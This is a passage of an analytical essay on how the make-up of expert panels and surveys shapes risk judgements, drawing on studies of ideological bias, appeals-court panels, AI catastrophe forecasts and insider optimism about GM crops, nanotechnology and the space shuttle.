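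Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the critique called for a correction. In an earlier version of the reply, they also pointed out that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, and suggested that the pair might be biased. Whether Auspurg and Brüderl are biased may be a fair question, but it does not affect whether the four teams counted.

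In *The new rule in economics* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman mocked all three papers, mainly for their treatment of statistical significance. Researchers often call a result significant if a pattern at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Borjas and Breznau's tables also marked results that met the 10% standard common in economics, and a table in their reply went up to 20%. Gelman's more serious point was that the data are noisy. He doesn't think a weak result should count as zero, and he wished the researchers had said openly how uncertain they were.

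#### What is left of the finding

Nine anti-immigration teams are too few to support a strong conclusion about how their results differ from those of pro-immigration teams. If the existence of an effect depends on how four teams are treated, it hardly matters whether that treatment is called an error or a choice. In Borjas and Breznau's own *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), the unadjusted gap between the two groups is about 5 points, with a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles the gap to about 10 points.

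One pattern in the same tables doesn't need that adjustment. Pro-immigration teams were about 12 percentage points less likely than all the other teams to report large, statistically significant negative effects, but no more likely to report large positive ones. This could mean that researchers look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. But the pattern comes from one comparison out of many, and ideology wasn't randomly assigned, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

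It is also unclear which result a biased researcher would have wanted. One commenter on the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. In the experiment, attitudes to immigration were almost uncorrelated with beliefs about whether it reduces support for welfare.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the teams' results varied enormously. Even in Borjas and Breznau's main models, ideology and all the adjustments combined explain only about 7% of that variation. Most of it therefore had little to do with ideology, and two teams with identical politics could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

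### Reviewers who like the conclusion

Experiments on peer review give firmer evidence, because researchers can randomly assign what each reviewer reads. Borjas and Breznau describe two. In the older one, Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had better or worse psychological well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had better well-being.

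Finseraas and colleagues did something similar, asking Norwegian researchers to review an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. All the reviewers judged the same research design, but those who read a version with left-liberal implications thought the design was better.

A study's conclusion is a poor reason to give its design a lower mark, because the quality of a design doesn't depend on what the study finds. These reviewers could still reasonably suspect a mistake when a conclusion contradicts much of what they know. That suspicion would be a good reason to doubt the conclusion or to look more closely at how the researchers carried out the work.

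### Judges from one party and from two

The reviewers in these experiments worked alone, but panel members usually talk to each other and may change each other's views. The United States courts of appeals provide a natural test of this, because three judges hear most cases. The courts assign the judges more or less at random, so neither the lawyers nor the judges choose the panel to suit the case.

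Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough measure of the judge's politics. In many contested areas of law, such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation, Democratic appointees cast more liberal votes than Republican appointees. The political leaning in a judge's votes was strongest when both colleagues on the panel were from the same party, and weakest when both were from the other party. A litigant who draws three judges from one party therefore faces better or worse odds than the judges' individual records would suggest.

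This did not happen in every kind of case. In criminal appeals, party made little difference to how judges voted. In abortion and death-penalty cases, party affected a judge's vote but who the other two judges were did not, perhaps because judges' convictions on those subjects are too strong for a colleague to shift.

A single dissenter may affect a panel's verdict without doing much to persuade the other members. Cross and Tiller (1998) argued in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* that a judge whose party differs from the majority's can act as a whistleblower. If the majority ignores an established rule to get the result it wants, the third judge can say so in a published dissent. The threat of that dissent may be enough to make the majority follow the rule.

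Earlier work suggested that judges who specialise in a subject vote more ideologically on it than non-specialists do. Miller and Curry (2017) built on this by asking whether specialists also influence the other judges on their panels. If they do, the most knowledgeable member of a panel could also be the one whose politics most affect its verdict.

### When like-minded people talk

Psychologists call the drift on one-sided panels group polarisation. After discussion, members of a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. Mondaq's *A Short Review of the Scholarship on Panel Effects* describes the political version, in which a Republican moves further right among Republicans and becomes more moderate among Democrats. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested group polarisation by having about sixty residents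 of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups from their own city. Most of the liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave anonymously afterwards. Views within each group also became more alike.

There are two standard explanations. The first is that most arguments raised in a like-minded group favour one side, so each member leaves with more reasons for that side than they brought. The second is that people want the group's approval, so they adjust their positions once they see what the others think. An anonymous vote reduces the second influence but not the first.

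A panel is sometimes right to reach a more extreme view than any of its members held alone. Suppose five reviewers each start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Each runs a different test and gets a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Alone, each would conclude that the chance of danger is about 11%. If the tests are independent, the five together should conclude that it is about 0.8%. But if all five have read the same test report, they have only one result between them and should stay at 11%. The discussion can feel the same in both cases, with five people each giving a reason to be reassured.

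### How much of this applies to AI?

The medical studies probably understate how much a panel's membership would affect its verdict on an AI's safety. RAND's doctors rated hundreds of narrowly described types of patient. People reviewing an AI often have to judge one very broad claim, such as that a model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe. They must first decide what the words mean, which leaves more room for their worldviews to influence the verdict.

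However, the surgeons agreed with the mixed panel about how often an operation was clearly inappropriate, and the courtroom experts recognised a bad police interview whoever had hired them. If AI reviewers behave the same way, changing the panel would rarely change the verdict on a model that had obviously failed. It would matter more in borderline cases, such as whether Anthropic's arguments in September 2026 supported calling the risk "low" or "very low".

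The forensic experiment is an imperfect guide to AI reviews. A court normally hears from both sides, but a developer may be the only party that commissions a review. Allegiance could be stronger in AI because an evaluator may work with the same developer for years, while the experts in the experiment had little more than a false belief about who their client was. It could also be weaker, because evaluators such as METR publish under their own name and risk their reputations if they are too generous. Researchers could test for allegiance by giving the same safety case to a few hundred qualified people, telling a random half that the developer wanted their opinion and the rest that a critic did.

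The studies of judges are the most relevant to panels that meet and talk. But courts assign judges to panels roughly at random, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. A panel reviewing an AI lacks both safeguards if its organiser picks the members and publishes a single agreed text.

AI differs most from medicine in that people seldom learn which reviewer was right. Suppose one reviewer thinks each release of a new model has a 0.2% chance of ending in disaster, and another thinks the chance is 4.8%. Both expect any given release to go well. It would take about 49 safe releases in a row to favour the first reviewer's estimate by ten to one, and by then the models would have changed so much that the early releases would be poor evidence about the later ones. If the panel blocks a release, nobody finds out whether the model would have been safe. Surgeons had the same problem with patients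 they didn't operate on, and randomised trials solved it, but nobody can run such a trial on a global catastrophe.

Reviewers get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a model misbehaves after release as often as its tests suggested. Being right about those is some evidence of good judgement, but a reviewer with an excellent record on small faults could still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

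Individual differences also make it hard to measure how an AI panel's composition affects its verdict. The immigration teams disagreed widely for reasons that had little to do with their declared views, and two AI panels with the same mix of employers and beliefs might do so too. An organiser who wants to know whether adding critics changed a verdict should therefore convene more than one panel of each kind. With only one of each, any difference might come from the individuals chosen rather than the added critics.

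## How far apart are risk estimates from different groups?

Forecasting studies and surveys are the closest thing to rival panels on AI. Their organisers have asked AI researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and typical answers range from a fraction of 1% to about 50%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but the studies also differ in how they define disaster, what period they cover and how they recruit people, so two estimates that look contradictory may be compatible with the same beliefs.

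### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. They answered dozens of questions, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute tried paying people partly for predicting what other participants would say.

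"Forecasting Existential Risks" (2023) counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within a five-year period, and as extinction if the population fell below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.35% among the experts and 0.01% among the superforecasters.

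Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. With 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the tenth-lowest answer to the twenty-first-lowest, so a slightly different group could easily have produced a different median. Individual answers also varied far more than the medians did. Even excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

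The institute noted that the gap in percentage points between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. The ratios for the two risks were similar, however. Readers who discussed the announcement pointed out that the experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4. The ratio for extinction through AI was 7.9. The gap on AI may therefore reflect a general difference between people who study a danger and people who don't, more than anything specific to AI.

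Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general worldview, perhaps about how fragile civilisation is, could have affected all three answers. Or some people may be more willing than others to give a large number for a rare event.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered disasters. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organisers kept the 10% definition of a catastrophe but asked people to assume a particular pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at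 mental and physical tasks by 2030.

The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030 the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2022 medians for superforecasters (2.1%) and AI experts (12%). Different people answered, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a forecaster's view of how fast AI will improve can matter as much as the group they come from. The 2022 superforecasters likewise more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

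To get an overall estimate, a forecaster has to weight the scenarios. With only two of them, the formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid).

Someone who accepts the 2% and 10% estimates and gives rapid progress a 20% chance arrives at an overall risk of 3.6%, while someone who gives it an 80% chance arrives at 8.4%. They agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be, but if a company's risk threshold were 5%, only the first person's estimate would fall below it.

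It is hard to say what weights the panel itself would use. In the first wave, the institute asked panelists to forecast what percentage of them would vote for each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. These vote shares differ from probabilities, since a person who expects 60% of the votes to go to one scenario may be almost certain that it will win. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*, which had presented the vote shares as probabilities.

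The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, with AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### When $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

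Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found much higher estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. They asked the experts about 24 types of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk.

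The median expert in the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% at most, even with rapid progress. The estimate in the Delphi study was over twenty times as high, but the two groups were answering different questions. The Delphi study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy as a catastrophe, while the institute's definition requires about 800 million deaths.

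The institute used the same sum, $100 billion, for its smaller disaster, so a cyberattack costing $120 billion would be a catastrophe in one study and a lesser event in the other. Annual cybercrime losses could approach that sum. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's experts expect $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

The two groups look much closer on the smaller disaster. The institute's experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, which is similar to the Delphi figures. This is only a rough check, because multiplying medians isn't strictly valid and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

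The studies also used different averages, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and the institute reporting medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot but barely change a median. Each Delphi participant rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The people who rated a risk had therefore often chosen to work on it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

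The most widely quoted figure from AI researchers is 5%. It comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For one question, respondents estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

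The table sets out these estimates with their definitions.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction through AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 3% (median) |
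| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe, as in the tournament | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
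| Experts, superforecasters and public, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% (medians) |

The author survey is now three years old, but researchers still use it as the human benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the survey's results with 241 language models' answers to the same question. The models' figure adds little independent evidence, since their training data very probably included the earlier surveys.

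The newest large survey of AI researchers seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. O'Donovan and colleagues presented the result as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative, long-term dangers.

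But if 3% of researchers name a risk, that doesn't mean researchers give it a 3% probability. Someone could think AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the world, regard misinformation as a certainty, and name misinformation as the bigger worry. A single-answer question measures what comes to mind first. The 3% figure also depends on how the answers were sorted, since another 4% fell into a separate category for alignment and control. The two surveys are consistent if many researchers see a small chance of catastrophe but worry mostly about other things.

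O'Donovan and colleagues also objected to asking AI researchers for such probabilities at all, because the format implies that they have special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the 2023 survey's lead author, concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends them because people used to say nobody in AI was worried and the survey proved them wrong. That defence is sound, but it shows only that some AI researchers are worried, which is a weaker claim than the one people usually use the 5% to support.

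### Who took part and who left

How respondents are recruited can greatly affect a group's estimate. In one extreme case, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the author-survey question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times that of the AI authors.

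The 2026 paper on the event mentions small changes in wording and two years of AI progress as possible reasons, but people who choose to attend an evening event on AI risk are hardly typical.

People who volunteer their estimates in public are not a representative sample either, because colleagues who think the risk is negligible have less reason to say so. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several public estimates from that autumn. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

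Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose leading concerns include AI risk. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage that one commenter quoted from the tournament's report.

If every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the median for all experts would be the 86th percentile of those who hadn't. This is because the lower half of the whole group would come entirely from the 58% who hadn't been to one, and 50 is 86% of 58. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median would move only to the 55th percentile of those who hadn't been to a meetup. The real effect must be smaller in both groups. The 42% of experts who had been to a meetup also includes experts on every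 subject, not just AI.

The nuclear estimates are a reason to doubt that effective altruism explains the whole gap. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in the movement, had estimated a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century. The experts put the chance of outright extinction at more than five times that. If they had just adopted the movement's opinions, their nuclear estimates should have been lower.

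Many experts also left early. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement give the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If experts who found the exercise silly were more likely to leave, the remaining group would seem more worried than experts in general. But experts might also have quit for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction, such as being busy. One commenter suspected that the bias began with who agreed to take part, because few professors would choose to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world, while superforecasters often do such things as a hobby. The professors who agreed may have been unusually open to odd ideas.

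Saeri and colleagues kept more of their participants, with 79% completing all three rounds, but their recruitment was looser. They invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included risk managers at financial companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. The study defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of AI's harms, so it probably left out engineers who had never thought much about those harms.

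AI Impacts did more to avoid this problem. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. Even so, only 15% responded. Researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, but the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers who were already firmly worried.

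Sceptics may still have stayed away. An informal poll by the survey's lead author suggested that up to 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents are like the people who answered, sceptics would make up 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts reports that this percentile is still 5%. The weak point is the assumption that the other non-respondents are like the people who answered, which nobody can check without persuading some of them to answer.

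Both surveys cover only part of the field, and the one by O'Donovan and colleagues has the lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people and reported a rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. Their analysis covers 4.3% of those invited.

### How wording changes the answer

The largest wording effect on record comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they asked another group for odds in the form "1 in X". The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

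The second group had also seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. These examples may explain much of the difference, because they reminded people how small a probability can be. Asking for a percentage also encourages people to answer with whole numbers between 1 and 99. Separating the two effects would require another experiment that used the same examples with both formats.

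An employee of the institute thought the change of format would affect experts less, because most had already formed views on the subject, and that superforecasters would be better still at handling small probabilities. A critic replied that the experts' answers could still fall substantially. If the change had even a hundredth of the effect on their answers that it had on the public's, the headline "AI experts see a 3% chance of extinction" would be very different.

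AI Impacts doubts that its own 5% has this problem. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant something minuscule. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave about the same numbers as those who hadn't, or slightly higher ones. This is fairly persuasive evidence that respondents' typical estimate is of that order of magnitude, but not that it is 5% rather than 2%.

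Smaller changes to the question also affected the AI authors' estimates. The survey had three versions of its extinction question, randomly assigned to different people. The median estimate was 5% for the general version and 10% for one that asked only about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction by all of them together. Naming a specific route may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

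The tournament's background material on AI was another possible anchor. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, so an expert unsure whether to write 0.5% or 5% may have leaned toward 5%.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap between experts and superforecasters has shrunk on many questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between the two groups in the panel's early waves. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. In the ninth wave, both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. They also gave similar dates for the smaller disaster, if it happens.

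None of those questions is the one they disagreed on in 2022. Superforecasters can think AI will very likely help to kill 50 people by 2050 and still think it very unlikely that AI will kill 800 million. The institute's highlights from the ninth wave give catastrophe medians only for experts, not for superforecasters or the public, so they can't show whether the superforecasters have changed their estimates.

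The experts have changed as well. The tournament recruited about 30 AI experts for a project on existential risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If this panel's estimates were closer to the superforecasters', that might only mean that the average economist is less worried than the average existential-risk researcher. Even in the rapid scenario, the panel's median for 2100 is below the 12% from 2022, although AI improved a great deal in the four years between. The change in who answered seems a more likely explanation than experts becoming less worried.

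The institute found no systematic differences among the four professions in those early waves, so replacing a computer scientist with an economist might change a panel's forecasts very little. But those waves mainly covered how AI would progress and spread, and with about 60 people per profession, only fairly large differences would show up. The published highlights from the ninth wave do not break the catastrophe estimates down by profession.

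The old disagreement seems to persist among people who hold strong views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, though the organisers had picked them because they disagreed. Neither side has much reason to defer to the other based on past forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

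The evidence shows that the groups have converged on how AI will develop and on moderate harms, but it is unclear whether they have converged at all on catastrophe. The institute could settle this by asking the original 2022 question again, without scenarios, of its current experts and superforecasters and as many of the original participants as it can find.

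## Are insiders too optimistic about their own technology?

Some of the experts in these forecasting studies build AI, and critics often discount what such people say about safety because they expect insiders to judge their own technology safer or more beneficial than the facts warrant. Most surveys can show only that insiders are more favourable than outsiders. If engineers put the chance of an accident at 1%, the public puts it at 10%, and the true figure is 0.5%, the engineers are more favourable than the public but still too pessimistic. To show that insiders are too optimistic, a critic needs an independent measure of the danger, such as an accident record.

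### Why insiders might be favourable

The simplest explanation for insiders' optimism is self-selection. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous or useless is unlikely to spend a career on it, so a field may fill up with people who liked it before they knew much about it. Motivated reasoning can add to the effect, because an engineer whose salary or reputation depends on a product has a reason to accept weak arguments for its safety. Familiarity can also add to it, since people tend to stop worrying about a machine they have worked beside for years without an accident. Or insiders may be optimistic because they know more, having seen how often the safeguards work.

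Each of these causes would produce a different pattern. If self-selection is responsible, new recruits should already be as favourable as veterans. If motivated reasoning is responsible, people's views should shift when they change employers, much as the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment gave different scores depending on who they thought had hired them. If familiarity is responsible, people should become less worried as uneventful years go by, even if they learn nothing new about the danger. If insiders are more favourable because they know more, they should also make more accurate predictions than outsiders.

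Testing most of these explanations would require following the same people for years. The surveys described here each questioned people at a single point in their careers, so the results can make some explanations more plausible but can't show which is correct.

### Scientists who develop and scientists who check

A small study of genetically modified (GM) crops found the sharpest split. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and had each arrange 36 statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Only one statement could go at each end, so the scientists had to decide what mattered most to them.

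Two outlooks emerged from a statistical analysis of these arrangements. Scientists with the first stressed that nobody can yet predict the crops' effects on ecosystems. Those with the second stressed that the crops are useful and pose no risks that conventional crops don't. The table shows the split among the 56 scientists who clearly fitted one outlook or the other. Some scientists appear in more than one row.

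| Scientists | "Unpredictable" | "Useful, no unique risks" |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists and related fields | 8 | 22 |
| Public funding only | 30 | 9 |
| Some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 16 |
| Employed by the GM industry | 0 | 11 |
| Risk researchers | 7 | 1 |

Discipline and funding are hard to separate in the whole sample because no ecologist had industry funding. Among the molecular biologists, seven of the 14 with only public funding held the favourable view, compared with 15 of the 16 with industry funding. They had similar training, so training can't easily explain that gap. Companies may hire and fund scientists who already like GM crops, or scientists may come round to their funders' view. Kvakkestad and colleagues could not tell which.

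The two camps rarely contradicted each other directly. Each was almost neutral about the claim the other agreed with most strongly. The sceptics' claim was that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risk, and the supporters' was that current GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as other crops. On a safety panel, the two groups might accept many of the same facts and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about which facts matter.

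A larger survey found a similar but milder pattern in nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, surveyed 404 experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. Among the scientists and engineers who develop the materials, 61% thought the benefits would greatly outweigh the risks, compared with 44% of scientists who study health and environmental effects and 28% of government regulators. Still, most people in all three groups thought the benefits would at least somewhat outweigh the risks, including 58% of regulators.

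The experts also rated the risk of 14 uses of nanomaterials, from computer chips to cosmetics. All three groups ranked the uses in roughly the same order, but the developers rated every one less risky than the regulators did. The developers and regulators seem to have disagreed about how worried to be in general.

Beaudrie and colleagues found that an expert's group explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The strongest predictor was how risky the expert thought ten other things were, including vaccines, pesticides and nuclear power plants. After they adjusted for this and for other attitudes and background, the groups no longer differed significantly. They concluded that the experts' attitudes explained the disagreement better than their jobs did.

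Part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The gap between developers and regulators was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for discipline and type of employer. But 97% of the regulators worked for government and very few of the others did, so adjusting for government employment comes close to adjusting for being a regulator. Also, one of the attitudes was the belief that nanomaterials pose new and uncertain risks, which is hard to distinguish from thinking they are risky.

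The link with views of other technologies is more convincing. A financial stake in nanotechnology doesn't give anyone a reason to play down the dangers of pesticides, so a general worldview about technology probably explains much of the disagreement.

Scientists' views of nuclear risk also seem to depend on where they work. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that those in universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. This held across fields. Life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers.

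*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, compared what appear to be the same 1,011 scientists with other residents of Colorado and New Mexico. About 28% of the scientists thought that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, against 65% of the general public. The scientists' knowledge may not explain this gap, because the figure for state legislators, few of whom can have known much nuclear physics, was about 27%. People can evidently be relaxed about nuclear waste without expertise, although only 98 legislators replied. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear laboratory, paid for the survey.

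Whether insiders look optimistic also depends on whom they are compared with. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites an early study that found nanotechnology experts as a whole more worried than the public. A developer could therefore be less worried than a regulator but more worried than the average member of the public.

### The space shuttle's accident record

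None of these surveys shows who was right. The space shuttle is a better test because it has an accident record. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated why the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

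NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of the risk, and about 39% at the engineers' estimate. The managers were far too optimistic. They also had evidence available of a higher risk, because the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the figure slightly below 1 in 100.

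The engineers were also insiders, and their estimates were about right. Some of them gave Feynman their estimates after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. Still, the people who worked on the hardware understood the danger much better than the people who ran the programme, so "insiders were too optimistic" is a poor description of what happened.

For the shuttle's main engines, the estimates look more like a textbook case of insider optimism:

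- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000.
- NASA's engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300.
- An independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100.
- NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Excluding the managers', the risk estimates rise with distance from the manufacturer. Yet a main engine never caused the loss of a shuttle. At the Marshall engineers' figure, the chance of 135 missions without such a loss was about 64%, and at 2 in 100 it was about 7%. NASA later improved the engines, so this is not a fair test of the 1986 estimates, but the record gives no reason to think that the manufacturer's engineers were too optimistic or that the outsider was the best judge.

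Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they hardly talked to their own engineers. He also described how officials became less cautious about a known fault, taking each flight that survived it as evidence that it was acceptable. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Challenger was lost when one of these seals failed.

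### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, proposed a general account of how certainty about a technology varies with distance from it. He argued that the people who produce the knowledge about a technology are often quite uncertain about it, because they know how much judgement went into each result. People one step away, who are committed to the technology or its institutions but rely on others' results, are the most certain, so they sit in the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance. Uncertainty is high again among people further out, who distrust those institutions or favour a rival technology.

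The shuttle fits this pattern fairly well, since its engineers were doubtful, its managers were confident and an independent adviser was doubtful. Rocketdyne's engineers are an exception, because they worked closely on the engine but were much more confident than the NASA engineers who oversaw it.

The nanotechnology survey suggests the opposite. When Beaudrie and colleagues asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, 11% of the developers answered "don't know", compared with 16% of the safety scientists and 23% of the regulators. The people closest to the technology were the most certain by this measure, but it is crude, because a developer can doubt many individual results and still be sure that the technology is worthwhile. "Closest" is also ambiguous, since a toxicologist who tests a nanomaterial on cells is further from the product than its inventor but closer to the evidence about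 its safety.

This ambiguity makes the trough hard to apply to AI. A researcher who trains a model, one who tests it for dangerous behaviour and an executive who reads their reports each see something the others don't. People who have spent years on a system may also become attached to it, so knowing its flaws may not make them doubt it more.

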